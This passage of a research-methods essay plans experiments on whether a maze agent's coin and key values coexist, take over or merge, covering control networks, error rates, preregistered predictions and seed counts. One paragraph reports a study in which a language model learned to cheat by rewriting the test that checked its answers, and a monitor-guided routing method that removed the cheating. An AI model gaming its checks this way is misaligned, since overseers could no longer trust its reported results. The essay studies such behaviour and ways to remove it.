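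Shilov and colleagues trained language models on English and Spanish stories, with one section of the weights reserved for Spanish, and measured how much information about Spanish leaked into the other weights. Leakage fell as the models grew from 8 to 64 million weights. The maze network is smaller than any of these models, so leakage could well be a problem, although a maze is a very different task.

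A direct check is to compare the network with one that never learned the target. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model on stories about 48 topics, with a removable module for each of four topics. They also trained five models from scratch without some or all of those four topics. Deleting a module gave almost the same performance as never training on its topic. The maze equivalent is to delete the coin group and compare the resulting agent with one trained in the same rooms without any reward for coins.

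Roland and colleagues could also adjust how strongly a topic was isolated by changing how often the general weights stayed frozen while the model learned from that topic. Using this method in the maze would give us controls with several degrees of separation. The score should rise steadily across them. If it jumps from 0.1 to 0.9 between two neighbouring settings, intermediate scores from real agents will be hard to interpret.

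Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) report the largest test of routing under reinforcement in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*. They trained a language model with 8 billion weights on arithmetic puzzles where it could cheat by rewriting the test that checked its answer. They also added two sets of weights to the model. When a monitor caught the model cheating, the update changed only the first set. Otherwise, it changed both. With both sets in place, the model learned to cheat in up to 38 per cent of its answers, but it almost never cheated after the researchers deleted the first set.

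A version without routing still cheated about 22 per cent of the time after the same deletion. Models trained without any intervention cheated in most of their answers, so deletion and the rest of the procedure seem to reduce cheating even without routing. Each routed maze agent therefore needs a control that is identical except that every update reaches both groups. Ward and colleagues also warn that useful skills can end up in the section marked for deletion. In the maze, the coin group could likewise learn part of the agent's navigation.

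These studies disagree about whether separation reinforces itself. Cloud and colleagues propose an effect called absorption, in which a section that has useful features for some behaviour also handles related examples, so even unrouted examples mostly train that section. Shilov and colleagues found such a pattern in the sizes of the updates, but Ward and colleagues saw no strong pattern in exploratory experiments with small reinforcement-learning tasks, and call their evidence for absorption weak. If absorption does operate under reinforcement, it would favour coexistence, because a coin value that formed early would keep receiving the updates from coins. The researcher could test this by switching off the routing halfway through training and tracking the separation score afterwards.

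### From controls to error rates

Suppose the researcher runs the full set of tests on 20 controls of each kind. The columns show the verdicts.

| True history | Coexistence | Takeover | Merging | Shared coding | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two values throughout | 17 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Key value lost | 0 | 16 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Two values replaced by one | 1 | 0 | 16 | 0 | 3 |
| Both targets in the same channels | 0 | 0 | 3 | 14 | 3 |

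The tests misclassified separate values as merged in one control out of 20, or 5 per cent. At that rate, if ten real agents all had separate values, the tests would still have a 40 per cent chance of classifying at least one as merged. One result of merging among ten agents is therefore weak evidence that merging ever happens. One error in 20 is also compatible with a true error rate anywhere from 0.1 to 25 per cent.

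The researcher should choose the thresholds using half of the controls and measure the error rates on the other half. Otherwise the measured rates will be too low, because the thresholds will fit the quirks of the networks used to choose them. The rates will probably still be somewhat too low, because real agents are likely to be messier than the controls.

Agreement between tests is weaker evidence if they tend to fail on the same networks. Suppose 18 of 20 control networks with two values have a separation score above 0.6, as do 2 of 20 with one value. A score above 0.6 is then nine times as likely if the values are separate as if they have merged. Getting the same result from a second test with the same error rates would raise the ratio to 81, but only if its errors were independent of the first test's. If both tests are wrong on the same four networks, the ratio stays at nine.

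Because every control goes through every test, the researcher can count how often two tests are wrong together. Some of these shared errors are predictable. The separation score and the activation swaps both depend on the search for the relevant channels, so missing a backup pathway can make both wrong. Tests with blended frames and tests in rooms without a frame both depend on how the network processes the frame. It seems safest to count each of these pairs as one piece of evidence, and to require agreement between a test of behaviour and a test of the network's internals.

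### What Team Shard asked in advance

Team Shard, the group behind the maze study, set a useful precedent for stating expectations before seeing results. Before the team published its findings, its leader, Alex Turner (TurnTrout online), invited readers to assign probabilities to possible results in *Predictions for shard theory mechanistic interpretability results*, and promised to publish whatever the outcome. The team had already finished its first round of experiments. Its members had recorded their own predictions along the way, but Turner left those for a later post.

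In answer to one question, readers gave probabilities that the network would have a single goal it planned towards, several goals active in different contexts, or "something else weirder". One gave these options 10, 60 and 30 per cent, and another 10, 20 and 70. A third put 99 per cent on "weirder" and wrote that the probability of several contextual goals depended on the definition. Someone who had been studying a network trained on Heist put 80 per cent on a single goal.

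Mini and colleagues concluded that the network had not learned a single misdirected goal. That counts against the first option but doesn't decide between the other two, because the question didn't include a rule for which evidence would separate them. Some other questions were about what the team would conclude. A reader answered one of these with "conclude what you want" instead of a probability.

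Questions with numbers in them worked better. Readers estimated the probability that editing activations could cut the agent's success at getting cheese by 90 per cent while cutting its success at reaching the corner by no more than a quarter. Three gave between 50 and 70 per cent. Subtracting the cheese vector lowered the median probability of turning towards the cheese at the decision square from 0.81 to 0.03, a fall of 96 per cent, and the agent turned towards the top right much more often. This comes close to a yes, but it measures one move, and the question was about reaching the cheese.

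The prediction that best distinguished shard theory from its rivals was less well supported. Before the project began, Turner had proposed testing whether straight-line distance to the cheese mattered after accounting for the number of steps. The first analysis found that it did, but a later one by his teammate Peli found only weak evidence for this.

The exercise also couldn't show whether values coexist or merge over time, because it examined one finished network. It would help to write down what to expect if an assumption holds and what to expect if it doesn't, as a commenter suggested. They argued that after a failed prediction alone, people can still explain the error away and keep whichever assumption they like best.

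### A rule for each run

The rule for the coin-and-key agent should therefore state what each outcome requires, clearly enough that someone outside the project could apply it. The thresholds below are placeholders that the researcher would replace with values from the controls before training any real agents.

| Verdict | Behaviour at the end | Tests inside the network | Time course |
|---|---|---|---|
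| Coexistence | Fetches lone coins and lone keys in at least 80 per cent of their own rooms | Separation score of at least 0.6 | Both own effects stay above 20 points once they have reached it |
| Takeover | Fetches one object in at least 80 per cent of its rooms and the other in under 20 per cent | The lost object's own effect is under 20 points, and opening its gate doesn't bring the pursuit back | Separation score of at least 0.6 at an earlier stage |
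| Merging | Fetches both objects, and also the gold star in rooms without a frame, but mostly ignores the colourless disc and rod | Separation score of at most 0.3, with the exit task intact | Separation score of at least 0.6 at an earlier stage |
| Shared coding | Choices in conflict levels follow the frame, and the star attracts little interest in rooms without one | Separation score of at most 0.3, and swapping one channel's activations changes the target | Any |

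An agent that meets the first two conditions for merging but never had a high separation score gets a separate verdict, "broad from the start". Counting it as a merger would greatly overstate the evidence for Ngo's hypothesis.

Every other result is undecided. This includes scores between 0.3 and 0.6, removals that also ruin the exit task, and removals that do no more damage than silencing random channels. It also includes an agent that ignores the frame and has a low separation score but shows no interest in the star. The researcher should report undecided runs with the rest, because dropping them would make the results look more unanimous than they are.

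The rule must also include a criterion for stopping training. One option is to call the score settled once it has varied by less than 0.1 over 2 million steps, then train for at least as many more steps as the run took to settle. A score that settles after 4 million steps would have to hold until 8 million. If it moves before then, the test starts over, and a run that hasn't settled by 40 million steps is undecided. A takeover leaves no separation score, so the test uses the weaker object's own effect instead.

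Doubling the length of a run is a compromise. An arrangement could easily last through the extra training and still change later, as with the long plateaus in Schaul and colleagues' model. Continuing a few runs for five times as long would show how often that happens. The verdict should state how many steps it covers and whether rooms of both colours were still producing sizeable updates.

### Counting seeds

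Each run gives one verdict, however many mazes the agent played. Testing on more mazes measures that network's behaviour more precisely, but it doesn't show what another seed would produce. If nine of ten seeds end in merging and each agent was tested on 1,000 mazes, treating the 10,000 mazes as independent would give a merging rate of 90 per cent with a misleadingly narrow margin of 0.6 points either way.

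If values merge in nine of ten runs, and each seed counts as one observation, the 95 per cent interval for the true merger rate runs from about 55 to 99.7 per cent. If the true rate were 55 per cent, nine or more mergers in ten runs would happen only about once in 40 experiments, and if it were 99.7 per cent, nine or fewer would be equally rare. Nine out of ten therefore supports the claim that merging happens in most runs under those conditions, but not that it is nearly universal. Eight out of ten would not be enough to support even the first claim, since the interval would start at 44 per cent, which is below half. Undecided runs should count towards the ten.

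Results from only a few seeds can be badly misleading. Ward and colleagues trained three models without intervention, and two collapsed, which pulled the average score of all three on the honest version of the task far below the original model's. Two collapses in three runs are compatible with a collapse rate between about 9 and 99 per cent. Ward and colleagues used eight seeds for their own method, but only one per method in a separate experiment with a larger model.

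The main grid adds a further risk because it has 12 conditions. If every run were equally likely to end in merging or coexistence, there would be about a 2 per cent chance that nine or more of ten seeds agreed in any one condition, and about a 23 per cent chance that this happened in at least one of the 12. The researcher should therefore name the main comparison before training starts, and the obvious choice is gold keys against silver keys, pooled across the grid.
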